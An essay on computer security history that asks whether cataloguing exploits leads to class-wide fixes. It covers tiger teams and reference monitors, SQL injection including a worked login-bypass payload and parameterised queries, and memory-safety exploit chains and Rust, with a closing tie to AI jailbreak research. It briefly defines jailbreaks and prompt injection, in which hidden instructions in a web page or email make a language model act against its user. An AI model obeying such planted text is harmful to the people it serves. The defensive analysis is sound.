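# When cataloguing individual exploits leads to a lasting fix, and what this says about AI jailbreak research

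## Exploits, catalogues and two kinds of fix

Much computer security research proceeds one attack at a time. A researcher finds and reports a way to make a system break its own rules, and the system's maker fixes it. In some fields this work ended with a rule that stopped a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had yet invented, while in others a new attack followed each repair. Researchers are now cataloguing attacks on AI systems, and the older fields offer some evidence about where that may lead.

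### The basic terms

Suppose a theatre cloakroom attendant hands a coat to anyone who can describe it. This habit is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system break its own rules (here, the rule that coats go back to their owners). A thief who watches a woman hand in a red coat and later asks for "the red one with the torn pocket" is using an exploit, a particular way of taking advantage of a vulnerability. If he sends a friend to ask, or asks for an umbrella instead, he is using a variant, a different exploit of the same flaw. A hotel clerk who gives parcels to anyone who knows a guest's name also treats knowledge as proof of ownership. All the vulnerabilities that share one cause make up a vulnerability class.

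The theatre manager might tell the attendant to ask what is in the pockets before handing over a red coat. That is a patch, a change that stops one exploit or a few variants. A camera over the counter would be a mitigation, because it makes theft harder but leaves the flaw in place. The manager could also introduce numbered tickets and a rule that no coat is handed over without its matching ticket. This is a principled fix, because enforcing a stated rule stops the whole class of exploits, however good the thief's story is. The rule is a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, and it contains no list of tricks. Tickets do nothing against a pickpocket, so whether they are good enough depends on the threat model, the manager's assumptions about what a thief can see, change and want.

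*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) defines a security flaw as a part of a program that can cause the system to violate its security requirements. Whether something is a flaw therefore depends on what the system is for. In the paper's example, letting users install their own programs on an air traffic control system seems plainly unsafe, but forbidding the owner of a personal computer to do so would be ridiculous. People who disagree about what a system must never do will also disagree about which of its behaviours are vulnerabilities.

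### What a catalogue can do

A catalogue is the published record of exploits in a field, whether or not anyone has organised it. Ordinary software has a very large one in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which gives each publicly reported vulnerability its own entry. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes the kinds of mistake behind the entries. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026), vulnerability information shows where a problem has appeared, while weakness information helps explain what allowed it to happen.

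One working exploit is enough to prove that a danger is real. A collection of exploits gives the builder of a defence something to test it on, although passing is only weak evidence that the defence will stop attacks outside the collection. Sorting the collection well may also reveal a shared cause. In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, Lord, Cable and Zabierek, then advisers at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, urge developers to ask how to prevent a whole class of similar defects instead of how to fix one. They also want manufacturers to track whether each class grows or shrinks. They complain that many of the bodies that issue CVE records leave out the cause of the defect, which both prevention and tracking depend on.

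A catalogue can also convince whoever would pay for a fix that it is needed. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, give the example of Multics, a shared operating system sold by Honeywell and, in their account, the most secure one available in the early 1970s. The US Air Force proposed a project to make it more secure, but Honeywell declined because it thought Multics was secure enough already. The Air Force then had Karger and Schell attack the system to show that the project was needed. The exploits persuaded Honeywell to carry out the existing plan, and the improved version later earned a high government security rating.

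A catalogue may serve one of these functions and fail at another. The clearest example is SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a form runs as a database command. Developers have had thorough documentation of the problem and effective defences for two decades, but CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* (2024) was still urging manufacturers to eliminate it. Cataloguing had revealed the cause long before, but had not persuaded enough of the people who would have to make the fixes.

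The problem is wider than one class. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities belong to "stubborn weaknesses", types of flaw that have appeared in an annual top 25 nearly every year since 2019.

### Where "penetrate and patch" came from

The complaint that finding and fixing holes leads nowhere is about as old as computer security. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the field to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals and held their data in the same memory. Universities could accept this, but the armed forces wanted to put secret files and users without clearance on the same computer. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told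 a conference that users' programs "must be considered to be hostile". A government task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation reported on the problem in 1970. Roger Schell, then an Air Force major, thought Ware's group had listed the problems but offered almost no solutions, so he commissioned a second panel under the consultant James Anderson.

Both men drew on the work of "tiger teams", groups with official permission to break into computer systems. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, recounts the exercises he took part in. Each time, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. GCOS, a General Electric system at the Pentagon, left a copy of part of its password list in memory, where a user could print it without leaving a trace. An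 intelligence organisation then put substantial effort into repairing basically the same system, and the team easily got round the repairs.

Multics had the best design of any system the team encountered, but they broke into it too. It checked that a user's request was valid before carrying it out, but the user could change the request between the check and the execution. Honeywell released a new Multics computer that corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into it through a flaw that the corrections had created.

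Schell called this routine the "penetrate and patch treadmill" and gave reasons to expect it to continue. New testers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they could. The holes come from human oversight in a difficult design problem, so the people who repair them are likely to make mistakes too. The defender also has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Trying every possible program against a large computer would show whether any holes remained, but it would take longer than the sun will last.

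Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) had already pointed out that a tiger team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system is still unknown. This was a rather theoretical worry in 1972, because no known tiger team had ever failed to find flaws. Schell thought the greater danger would come later, when teams began to fail and somebody took the failure as proof of safety.

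Anderson's panel proposed something different in kind, the reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, program or device against a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

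In the cloakroom, this means an attendant nobody can bribe, at the only exit, following a procedure short enough to check line by line.

The panel could then explain, without finding another hole, why GCOS was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed a service such as reading a file, it called the supervisor, the central part of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always apply. The supervisor could not count as the checking mechanism either, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

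The software part of a reference monitor became known as the security kernel. Schell claimed that, given a mathematical model of the access rules and a kernel that follows the model exactly, no program outside the kernel can cause a leak, even by using attacks the kernel's designers never imagined. Such a kernel is a principled fix in the full sense, but it was harder to achieve than Schell made it sound. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe two complications: some trusted programs had to be exempt from the rules, and it was impossible in practice to remove every "covert channel", a path by which information leaks through a feature not designed for communication.

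Ware's task force took its access rules from the existing rules for paper documents, above all the rule that nobody may read material above their own clearance, so the tiger teams did not discover it. Peters had argued in 1967 for confining the critical code to a few well-tested units. Rand had run some penetration studies for the government by then, so experience of break-ins may well have influenced the thinking. Still, the military had a usable written specification before it had much of a catalogue, and the exploits mainly showed that existing systems did not meet it.

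Having the right idea was not enough either. Lipner, who worked on these projects, records in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that senior Air Force executives expected industry to solve any problem worth solving. Funding collapsed, and by 1976 the Air Force had cancelled the attempt to rebuild Multics around a kernel. The ideas passed into the Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for rating the security of commercial products. Government and vendors invested heavily in it and later largely abandoned it.

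Penetration testing had defenders throughout. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues present it as a cost-effective tool while designs like the security kernel were unfinished. Landwehr and colleagues go further, arguing that even a system built by better methods needs testing, because programmers can reintroduce in the code a flaw that the specification had avoided. Schell's argument is strongest against using testing to certify a system as secure, and much weaker against using it to learn how systems fail.

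### Early attempts to sort the flaws

While some researchers were designing kernels, others tried to learn more from the flaws already found. The final report of the RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin et al., 1976), sorted operating-system flaws into seven categories and described 17 actual flaws from three systems in detail. One category was incomplete checking of the values users pass to the system. Another, "asynchronous validation", fits the Multics flaw, where the check and the action happened at different times. The later taxonomy *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* draws an encouraging lesson from the project, that a small number of fundamental defects recur in different contexts.

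The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California was more ambitious. According to Landwehr and colleagues, the researchers recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems, hoping to find patterns that a computer could search for. They reduced their initial ten categories to four. They believed they had a very successful method for finding errors, but it proved hard to automate. They never published the database, and it no longer exists. Researchers in the field shifted from finding flaws to trying to build systems without them.

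So a catalogue can reveal shared causes without providing a fix. Classifying 17 or 100 cases as "incomplete checking" identifies what went wrong in them, but it doesn't give programmers a rule that makes the mistake impossible.

How people sort flaws also affects which patterns they notice. Landwehr and colleagues point out that a taxonomy is never neutral, because it embodies a theory of the things it classifies. They classify 50 flaws by how each entered the system, when it entered, and where in the system it sits. By their count, 22 entered during requirements, specification or design, before anyone had written the code, though they warn that the 50 are not a random sample and the proportion may not hold elsewhere. A list arranged by the attacker's technique would have hidden this pattern and made it harder to think of fixing the design.

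### Three attacks on AI systems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. An altered photograph, for instance, may look unchanged to a person but get the wrong label from an image classifier.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user.

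In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. The user may be the victim and may have typed nothing unusual.

### How to tell that a class has closed

A principled fix may close a vulnerability class, or defenders may issue one patch or mitigation after another while the class stays open. A field can fall between these outcomes, so comparing fields requires a test. A reasonable test of whether a class has been closed is that its share of newly reported vulnerabilities falls and new variants fail against the rule that defenders have deployed.

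The measure has to be a class's share of all entries, because the total keeps rising. The Hacker News (2026) cites the US standards institute NIST as saying that submissions to the CVE programme rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Over such a period, a class could produce more entries every year even as its share fell.

But a falling share is weak evidence on its own. Researchers may have lost interest in the class, or another class may have grown quickly. The labels may also have got worse, which is a current concern because NIST has responded to the growing number of entries by adding its own analysis only to those that meet certain priorities. The vulnerabilities researchers report can differ from those criminals use, so MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2025) looks separately at the weaknesses behind vulnerabilities with known exploitation.

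The second part of the test is therefore to have someone who knows the rule try to beat it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Replaying old exploits is not enough, because a patch written to block just those exploits would pass.

A rule can withstand adaptive attacks but protect only the software whose developers apply it. The standard remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which CISA describes as making the system treat user input as data and never as code. An application that uses such queries throughout can eliminate this class of flaw from its own code while other applications still ship with it, so the test can have different results for a single product and for the industry.

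## SQL injection: separating commands from data

Most websites keep their records in a database and communicate with it in a language called SQL. To look something up, a program sends the database a command, called a query, as text. SQL injection is possible when the program mixes what a visitor typed into that text in a way that leaves the database unable to distinguish the visitor's input from the command.

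### A login form, attacked and repaired

The textbook case is a login form, and this version follows Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). The program holds some fixed pieces of SQL and joins them around whatever name and password the visitor enters. If Alice enters "alice" and "rosebud", the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice' AND password='rosebud'
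```

The query selects every account with that name and password. The single quotes mark where each piece of text starts and stops. If the database returns an account, the program logs Alice in.

Now an attacker enters "alice" as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password. The program joins the pieces exactly as before:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='alice' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

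The attacker's first quote mark closes the password, leaving it empty, so the database reads the OR that follows as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now means "either the name is alice and the password is empty, or a equals a". The second half is always true, so the database returns every account. The program finds a match and logs the attacker in.

The database worked correctly, because it received a valid command and carried it out. Nothing in the text it received showed which characters came from the programmer and which from the attacker.

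A parameterised query keeps that information. The programmer writes the command with placeholders where the input will go:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name=? AND password=?
```

The login then happens in four steps:

1. The program sends this command to the database without any input in it.
2. The database parses the command, which means working out its grammatical structure. It finds two comparisons joined by AND, each with an empty slot for a value.
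3. The program sends the name and the password separately, as the contents of the first and second slots.
4. The database compares those contents with the stored names and passwords, character by character.

If the attacker tries the same trick, the database looks for an account whose password really is `' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. The quote mark cannot end a string and the OR cannot add a condition, because the database parsed the command before it received the input. The same is true of any other input, so this is a principled fix.

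### Filters and the ways around them

SQL injection reached print in December 1998, when *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. The article showed how a visitor to a website could add commands to the site's queries to Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5, which accepted several commands in a row. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had already told Microsoft about this, and the company reportedly answered that it was not a problem.

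One type of Microsoft web file had some protection, called escaping. It doubled each single quotation mark in the input, so O'Brian became O''Brian, and SQL treated the doubled mark as an ordinary character. The article described a way around this by attacking a field that held a number. Numbers in SQL aren't enclosed in quotation marks, so the attacker could type a command after the number without having to close a quotation first.

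The article advised programmers to escape quotes in text and check that numbers contained only digits. "Best of all", it added, they should stop putting raw SQL in their web applications and instead call procedures stored in the database, passing the visitor's input as parameters. This article, the first on the exploits, contained a patch, a way around an earlier patch, and something close to the eventual fix.

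The attacks continued for years afterwards. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (2000), by the same researcher, describes a break-in through the SQL of a web forum program. A later citation from the Pwnie Awards, a security prize, mentions a wave of automated attacks that reportedly compromised more than half a million websites.

Many developers responded with filters that searched the input for dangerous characters or words. *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) describes how attackers evaded these filters by writing their commands in another encoding, for example as a string of numbers standing for letters, which the filter let through and the database decoded. To stop this, a developer would have to know how every layer of software between the visitor and the database decodes text. The filters also blocked harmless input, since many ordinary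 sentences contain "select" or "from" and many names contain an apostrophe.

Escaping worked better but left open the gap exploited in the 1998 article. Su and Wassermann's main example, from 2006, is an online shop that escapes quotes but can still be made to reveal every stored credit card number. The card type is a number, which the query doesn't enclose in quotes, so an attacker can add SQL to that field without typing a quote.

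Escaping could also fail when the developer had correctly escaped the user's input. In what Halfond and colleagues call a classic example, someone registers under a name made up of "admin", a quote mark and the symbol that makes SQL ignore the rest of a line. The site escapes the name and stores it safely. When the user later changes their password, the program fetches the name from the database and joins it into a new command without escaping it. The database then changes the administrator's password instead. The developer had expected untrusted text to come in through a form, but here it came from the site's own records.

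### Seven types of attack and one definition

By 2006 the catalogue was large enough to need sorting. Halfond and colleagues divided the known attacks into seven types:

| Type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Tautology | Adds a condition that is always true, as in the login example |
| Illegal query | Provokes an error message that reveals how the database is organised |
| Union query | Attaches a second query, so that the page shows data from another table |
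| Piggy-backed query | Adds a separate command, for instance one that deletes a table |
| Stored procedure | Runs or exploits routines kept inside the database |
| Inference | Extracts data through yes-or-no questions, judging the answer from the page's behaviour or its delay |
| Alternate encoding | Disguises any of these attacks from a filter |

They warned that each type has "countless" variations. They then assessed 17 proposed defences against the seven types, by analysis rather than by attacking them. One tool, designed to detect conditions that are always true, stopped only the first type. Of the tools that examined queries as they ran, only three explicitly dealt with disguised encodings, and all three interpreted the query the same way the database would.

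The table sorts attacks by technique, and a developer could build seven defences from it without noticing what the attacks share. Su and Wassermann identified the common element in the same year. They start from the parse tree, a diagram of a command's grammar in which each branch is a phrase and the smallest branches are single words or values. When Alice logs in, "rosebud" occupies one branch by itself, as a value. The attacker's input ends one value, adds an OR and begins another comparison, so it is spread over several branches, and no branch contains the whole input and nothing else.

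The formal definition makes this exact. Let P be the program, let i₁, …, iₙ be the inputs, and let q = P(i₁, …, iₙ) be the query that the program builds from them. The program may alter an input first, for example by escaping it, so let fₖ(iₖ) be the k-th input as it appears in the query. The developer also chooses a set U of grammatical categories that input may take, such as numbers, pieces of text or column names. An input has a valid form if some branch of the parse tree belongs to a category in U and contains exactly that input. The query q is an injection attack if two conditions hold:

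- q has a valid parse tree. (Otherwise the database would reject it and no harm would follow.)
- For at least one k, fₖ(iₖ) does not have a valid form in that tree.

This definition depends only on SQL's grammar, which is finite and written down, and on the developer's choice of U, so it contains no attack strings. Even a completely new attack has to make the database read some input as more than a number or a name, which the definition forbids.

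A program can also check the definition automatically. Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCHECK, puts a marker at each end of every input and keeps the markers in place when the input becomes part of a query. It then parses the query with a modified grammar in which a pair of markers may surround only something in U. They proved that SQLCHECK lets a query through if and only if it is valid SQL and not an attack. They tested it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language, it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about three milliseconds per query.

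The test used a catalogue of attacks that other researchers had compiled from published advisories and similar sources. Su and Wassermann did not rely heavily on the result. They already expected it from their proof, so the test mostly showed that they had written the tool without a serious mistake. They also pointed out that nobody had designed the attacks to beat SQLCHECK. Its markers were random four-letter strings, and an attacker who knew this could keep guessing until one worked. This adaptive attack would have succeeded against the first version of the tool even though the theorem was correct. Their remedy is to escape any marker that appears in the input.

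The definition treats the fixed parts of the query as what the programmer intended, so it does not count a programmer's mistake in writing the query as an attack. The right choice of U also depends on the application. Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, lets users save whole search conditions, so a condition that is always true is just a broad search there. For most input fields, though, the developer can specify what is allowed in a word or two, such as "number" or "name". Parameterised queries enforce the strictest common choice, which allows input only as a value.

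### What the catalogue contributed

At least some programmers could use parameters by December 1998, since the article that publicised the exploits recommended them. Apart from preventing attacks, parameters save work by letting a database parse a command once and run it many times with different values. The idea therefore cannot have come from the long list of exploits that followed the article.

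However, not every database offered the fix at first. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) notes that MySQL introduced prepared statements, its version of the technique, only in 2004. Until then, many developers who had read about the attacks would have had to switch databases to get the best defence.

The catalogue of exploits is more likely to have contributed to the definition than to the fix. Su and Wassermann report that their distinction between legitimate and malicious queries held in every example they had seen, which suggests that they arrived at it partly by looking at examples. The definition gave researchers a way to judge a defence without trying every known attack on it. But it came eight years after the recommendation to use parameters, so it explained why an existing fix worked.

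Demand for a fix also contributed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010. He says that a decade of break-ins and leaks then led to better defaults, and that SQL injection is now rare in websites. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equally complete fix, because language models do not separate instructions from data. He gives no figures for the decline, but the order of events is plausible. It suggests that the damage did more than the catalogue to bring about the fix, since published exploits had been available throughout the period in which few websites had dealt with the problem.

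### Making the safe form the default

A parameterised query protects only the places where a developer uses one. Halfond and colleagues even list stored procedures and prepared statements among the "pseudo-remedies" for SQL injection, which seems to contradict the CISA and FBI advice. In their example, a stored procedure receives the name and password as parameters, but then joins them into a new SQL statement and runs it, which repeats the original mistake of mixing input with commands. Every query has to keep the two apart, including queries that the database builds for itself.

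That requires a lot of attention. One of the applications in the SQLCHECK test, an online bookshop of about 9,000 lines, built complete queries at 56 points. According to Halfond and colleagues, many of the vulnerabilities in real applications arose because developers tried to check their input but missed a place or checked it badly.

Making the unsafe version difficult to write is more reliable. Halfond and colleagues describe two early systems of this kind, SQL DOM and Safe Query Objects, both from 2005. These systems replace string joining with an interface that relies on types, the labels a programming language uses to distinguish kinds of value. Suppose the database library accepts only values of the type "query", and the only way to make one is to combine SQL written in the program with separate parameters. A string that contains a visitor's input then has the wrong type, and the compiler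 rejects the program before anyone can run it, so developers don't need to know about SQL injection to write safe queries.

The same approach works for cross-site scripting, a related flaw in which an attacker's text becomes part of a web page and the visitor's browser runs it as a program. Su and Wassermann show that their definition also covers this flaw. The attacker's text closes a tag that the programmer opened, much as the quote mark closed the password. A web framework can prevent this by encoding every value it inserts into a page, unless the developer explicitly turns encoding off.

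CISA and the FBI recommend this kind of default for SQL, with libraries that make the secure method the normal one and a check on every code change a developer submits. They describe sanitizing input as brittle and hard to enforce at scale. The weakness of safe defaults is that they protect only new code. Halfond and colleagues noted that the 2005 systems required developers to learn a new way of working and did nothing for programs already in use.

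### Why a solved problem is still common

SQL injection ranked second, behind cross-site scripting, in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. In September 2026 the public vulnerability database GCVE held about 28,600 records that cited SQL injection. Joe, a contributor to a security mailing list, pointed out that it is one of five weaknesses that have been on the Top 25 since 2009. His post lists it as "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure", which is nearly Su and Wassermann's definition.

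SQL injection's rise from third to second is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more SQL injection records than in the previous year's data, but the total number of records also grew. The organisations that publish the records also labelled 67% of them with a cause, up from 53%, and MITRE stopped converting those labels to a simplified list.

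MITRE's ranking combines the number of reported vulnerabilities with their average severity, and doesn't measure the harm they caused. Only four of the SQL injection flaws in the 2025 list were known to have been exploited, compared with 20 for a similar flaw in which input reaches the operating system's command line.

This may explain how SQL injection can be rare in websites, as David C believes, and still rank second on the list. A record typically describes a flaw in a software product and counts once, however many people use the product. Thousands of obscure programs written with old coding practices can keep SQL injection near the top while most large sites run on frameworks that prevent it.

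A single lapse can still do a lot of damage. The attack that prompted the 2024 alert hit a file-transfer product made by Progress in 2023. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security firm Emsisoft of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people. Security companies make the mistake too. Fortinet sells FortiWeb, a firewall meant to protect web applications from attacks such as SQL injection. In July 2025 CISA added an SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, as thrunt's *Fortinet FortiWeb SQL Injection Vulnerability* records.

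Some of the remaining cases have a technical cause. A parameter can hold a value but not a column name, so parameters don't help when a website lets visitors choose which column to sort by. The developer has to handle that case separately, for instance by accepting only names from a fixed list. GCVE's records include a critical flaw from February 2026 in the sorting part of a query in the accounting program FacturaScripts. Mature codebases can also be vulnerable. *SQL Injection Vulnerabilities*, a list of advisories, has an entry from May 2026 for the core of Drupal, a long-established system for building websites.

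CISA's August 2026 review, as reported by Help Net Security, blames the survival of such flaws mainly on organisational culture rather than technical difficulty. The review refers to a 2007 MITRE report on "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, which are well-documented mistakes that are obvious to find and trivial to exploit. Three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met that standard two decades ago. According to the 2024 alert, fixes have also been slow because customers bear most of the cost when a manufacturer leaves security out.

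That explanation is probably right for new products, where using the safe form takes a developer almost no extra effort. It is a little unfair to the owners of old ones. They have to find and rewrite every query in a program that may be twenty years old, then check that the program still works, all to remove a flaw that no attacker may have noticed yet.

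## Memory safety: from blocking exploit steps to removing the bug class

Memory safety has been harder to achieve than preventing SQL injection. The rule is simple: a program should access only the memory that belongs to the object it is working with, and only while that object exists. But for decades the rule was difficult to enforce in the languages used to write operating systems and browsers. Defenders mostly left the flaws in place and tried to block the ways attackers exploited them, and attackers kept finding other ways.

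Memory errors cause a large share of software vulnerabilities. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) cites a 2019 analysis in which Microsoft attributed about 70% of the CVEs in its products over the previous decade to memory errors. Google estimated in 2024 that they account for 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the software's maker has a fix.

### Overflows and stale pointers

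A computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots, and a pointer is a stored slot number that a program uses to find something. C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, let programmers handle pointers directly but rely on the programmers to make sure each pointer is still valid.

Suppose a program reserves eight slots for a visitor's name. The next four slots hold a return address, the location of the instruction the program will run after it finishes with the name. If the program copies in a twelve-character name without checking its length, the last four characters replace the return address. This is a buffer overflow, and it lets an attacker use those four characters to control what the program does next.

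In a use-after-free, a program releases a piece of memory but keeps a pointer to it and uses that pointer later. By then, the system may have given the memory to something else. If an attacker can fill it with their own data, the program will read that data as if it were the original contents.

### From a bad pointer to control of the program

Neither error is an attack yet. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (2013), broke the usual exploit into six steps and named a policy that would stop each one:

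| Step | What the attacker does | Policy that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a pointer lead outside its object, or to an object that no longer exists | Memory safety |
| 2 | Gets the program to read or write through that pointer | Memory safety |
| 3 | Changes a code pointer, such as a return address | Code pointer integrity |
| 4 | Sets it to the address of the code they want to run | Address randomisation |
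| 5 | Gets the program to jump to that address | Control-flow integrity |
| 6 | Runs the code | Non-executable data, if the attacker supplied the code |

The steps can repeat, because an attacker can use one corrupted pointer to corrupt others. A small error may therefore let the attacker read and write almost anywhere in memory.

After step 2, an attacker could instead overwrite the program's own instructions, alter its ordinary data or read out its secrets, all without redirecting a jump. A defence at step 5 doesn't stop these attacks, but memory safety blocks all of them at the start.

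### Thirty years of blocking later steps

In the classic exploit, code injection, the attacker's input contained machine instructions, and the overflow replaced the return address with the address of those instructions. The first defence against such overflows was the stack cookie, a secret value that sits between the program's variables and the return address. The program checks the cookie before using the return address, and stops if the value has changed.

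This works if the attacker has to write over everything between the name and the return address. But some errors let an attacker write directly to a chosen slot and skip the cookie, and an attacker who can read the cookie can put it back afterwards. Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) report that cookies typically add less than 1% to running time, which helps explain why they became popular despite these gaps.

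Non-executable memory blocked the injected code itself. The processor does not run instructions from memory that holds data, and memory that holds code is read-only. Attackers don't need to bring their own code, as this defense assumed, because a large program already contains most of the instructions they could want. In return-oriented programming, the attacker strings together short fragments of the program's existing code, each ending in a return instruction that leads to the next. Szekeres and colleagues saw no policy that could stop an attack at this point, since a program has to be able to run its own code.

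Defenders then tried to hide the addresses. Address space layout randomisation loads the parts of a program at different positions each time, so that the attacker doesn't know where the useful fragments are. It depends on keeping those positions secret, and the secrecy failed in several ways. Many systems left some parts at fixed positions. Older 32-bit machines had few enough possible positions that an attacker could guess them. The most serious problem was that a memory error often lets an attacker read memory as well as write to it, who could then leak one pointer and work out the rest from it. Browsers made this easier, because a script on a web page can leak an address and adjust the attack during the same visit.

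Researchers responded by shuffling code more finely, down to individual instructions. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert write in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (2026) that it took over a decade to show that shuffling code alone could not stop code reuse.

Control-flow integrity depends less on secrecy. Before the program runs, a tool lists the legitimate destinations of each jump, and the program then checks every jump against that list. An attack fails if it needs a jump to a destination that isn't listed. Attackers adapted by calling whole functions, which are legitimate destinations, in an order that suited them.

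Attackers could also change a program's data without altering its jumps, which is called a data-only attack. In an example from Szekeres and colleagues, a program stores whether the user is an administrator in a variable called `isAdmin`. An overflow changes it from false to true, so the program runs its existing administrator code for an ordinary user. Jacobs and colleagues describe later work showing that attackers can chain such changes in real programs to carry out arbitrary computations.

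The mitigations still made exploits much harder to write, and several added very little overhead. But each relied on an assumption about what an attacker would need, and attackers only had to find an exploit that broke that assumption.

### Finding the false assumption in advance

Jacobs and colleagues call this property fragility. A defence is fragile if it is prone to fail when its assumptions about its deployment environment, the attacker's abilities or the surrounding software are false or only partly true. They look for gaps in a defence's design and exclude ordinary programming mistakes.

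They draw memory exploitation as a graph. Each point is something an attacker can have, such as a stale pointer or knowledge of where the code sits in memory. Each arrow is an action that uses what the attacker has to gain something new. Some actions have several requirements. For example, to overwrite a code pointer usefully, an attacker may need both a way to write and an address worth writing. The graph has more than 50 arrows that a defence could block.

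To test a defence, a program removes the arrows that the defence blocks and then works out what the attacker can still reach:

1. It starts with what every attacker has, namely some input to send and some memory that the target has allocated.
2. It adds every capability whose requirements the attacker now meets.
3. It repeats this until nothing new appears.
4. If the result includes an attacker's goal, such as stealing data or running arbitrary computations, the design has a gap.

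Jacobs and colleagues mapped 40 defences in this way, and the test found several historical failures. Researchers in one line of work had checked only writes, assuming that reads could not corrupt memory. The graph shows that this assumption is wrong, because a program that reads a pointer from the wrong place then uses a pointer the attacker selected. The test found all four published attacks on this design. It also found that fine-grained code shuffling fails once an attacker can read the code, and that Code Pointer Separation stops attackers from overwriting a code pointer directly but lets them swap one valid code pointer for another.

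These successes are weaker than they look. The graph came from a survey of published attacks, including the ones that broke these defences, so the test was bound to do well on them. A fairer reading is that a designer with such a graph at the time would have had to justify assuming that reads were harmless. That would probably have been enough to expose the problem with the write-only checkers, since the danger of corrupted reads had been understood for years before anyone applied that knowledge to these checkers.

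The graph is more informative about combinations that fewer people have studied. Suppose a C++ program is protected by control-flow integrity, and part of it is rewritten in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Each part is safe from hijacking on its own. The C++ part can still corrupt a code pointer, because its defence only checks pointers when the program jumps through them. The Rust part doesn't check them, because Rust code could not have corrupted them. If the C++ part corrupts a pointer that the Rust part later uses, the attacker gets control. Mergendahl and colleagues had already demonstrated this attack, and the graph reproduces it even with one of the strongest forms of control-flow integrity in use.

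Jacobs and colleagues then listed the smallest sets of early-stage defences that would fully protect C or C++ code by itself, and found 55. Only four of them still gave full protection when the code was combined with Rust. Those four prevent bad pointers from being created, while the other 51 each include a defence that catches a bad pointer only when it is used, which is too late if Rust code uses it. Because this result comes from a model that assumes nothing separates the Rust code from the C or C++ code, it identifies potentially vulnerable combinations but doesn't prove that all of them can be attacked.

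Moving a defence to new hardware can have the same effect. Graphics processors, which now do much of the computing for AI, lack the non-executable memory and read-only code that ordinary processors have had for two decades. When the researchers removed those two protections from the model, every defence against control-flow hijacking became fragile, because attackers could overwrite the code. Defences that enforce memory safety directly were unaffected.

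### Rust in Android

Android, Google's operating system for phones, has made the best-documented attempt to remove the errors themselves, using the programming language Rust. Rust gives each piece of memory a single owner in the program and releases it when the owner is finished. The compiler rejects a program in which a pointer might outlive the thing it points to, and the running program checks that a position in a list exists before using it. Code that the compiler can't verify, such as code that controls hardware, has to go in a block marked "unsafe". About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

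Around 2019, Google's Android developers began to write more of their new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Google (2024) explains why this works. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and their density falls as people find and fix them. Five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. In Google's simulation, the number of memory vulnerabilities dropped sharply even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because the unsafe code was getting older.

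The real figures followed a similar path. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (Google, 2022), and Google projected 36 for 2024.

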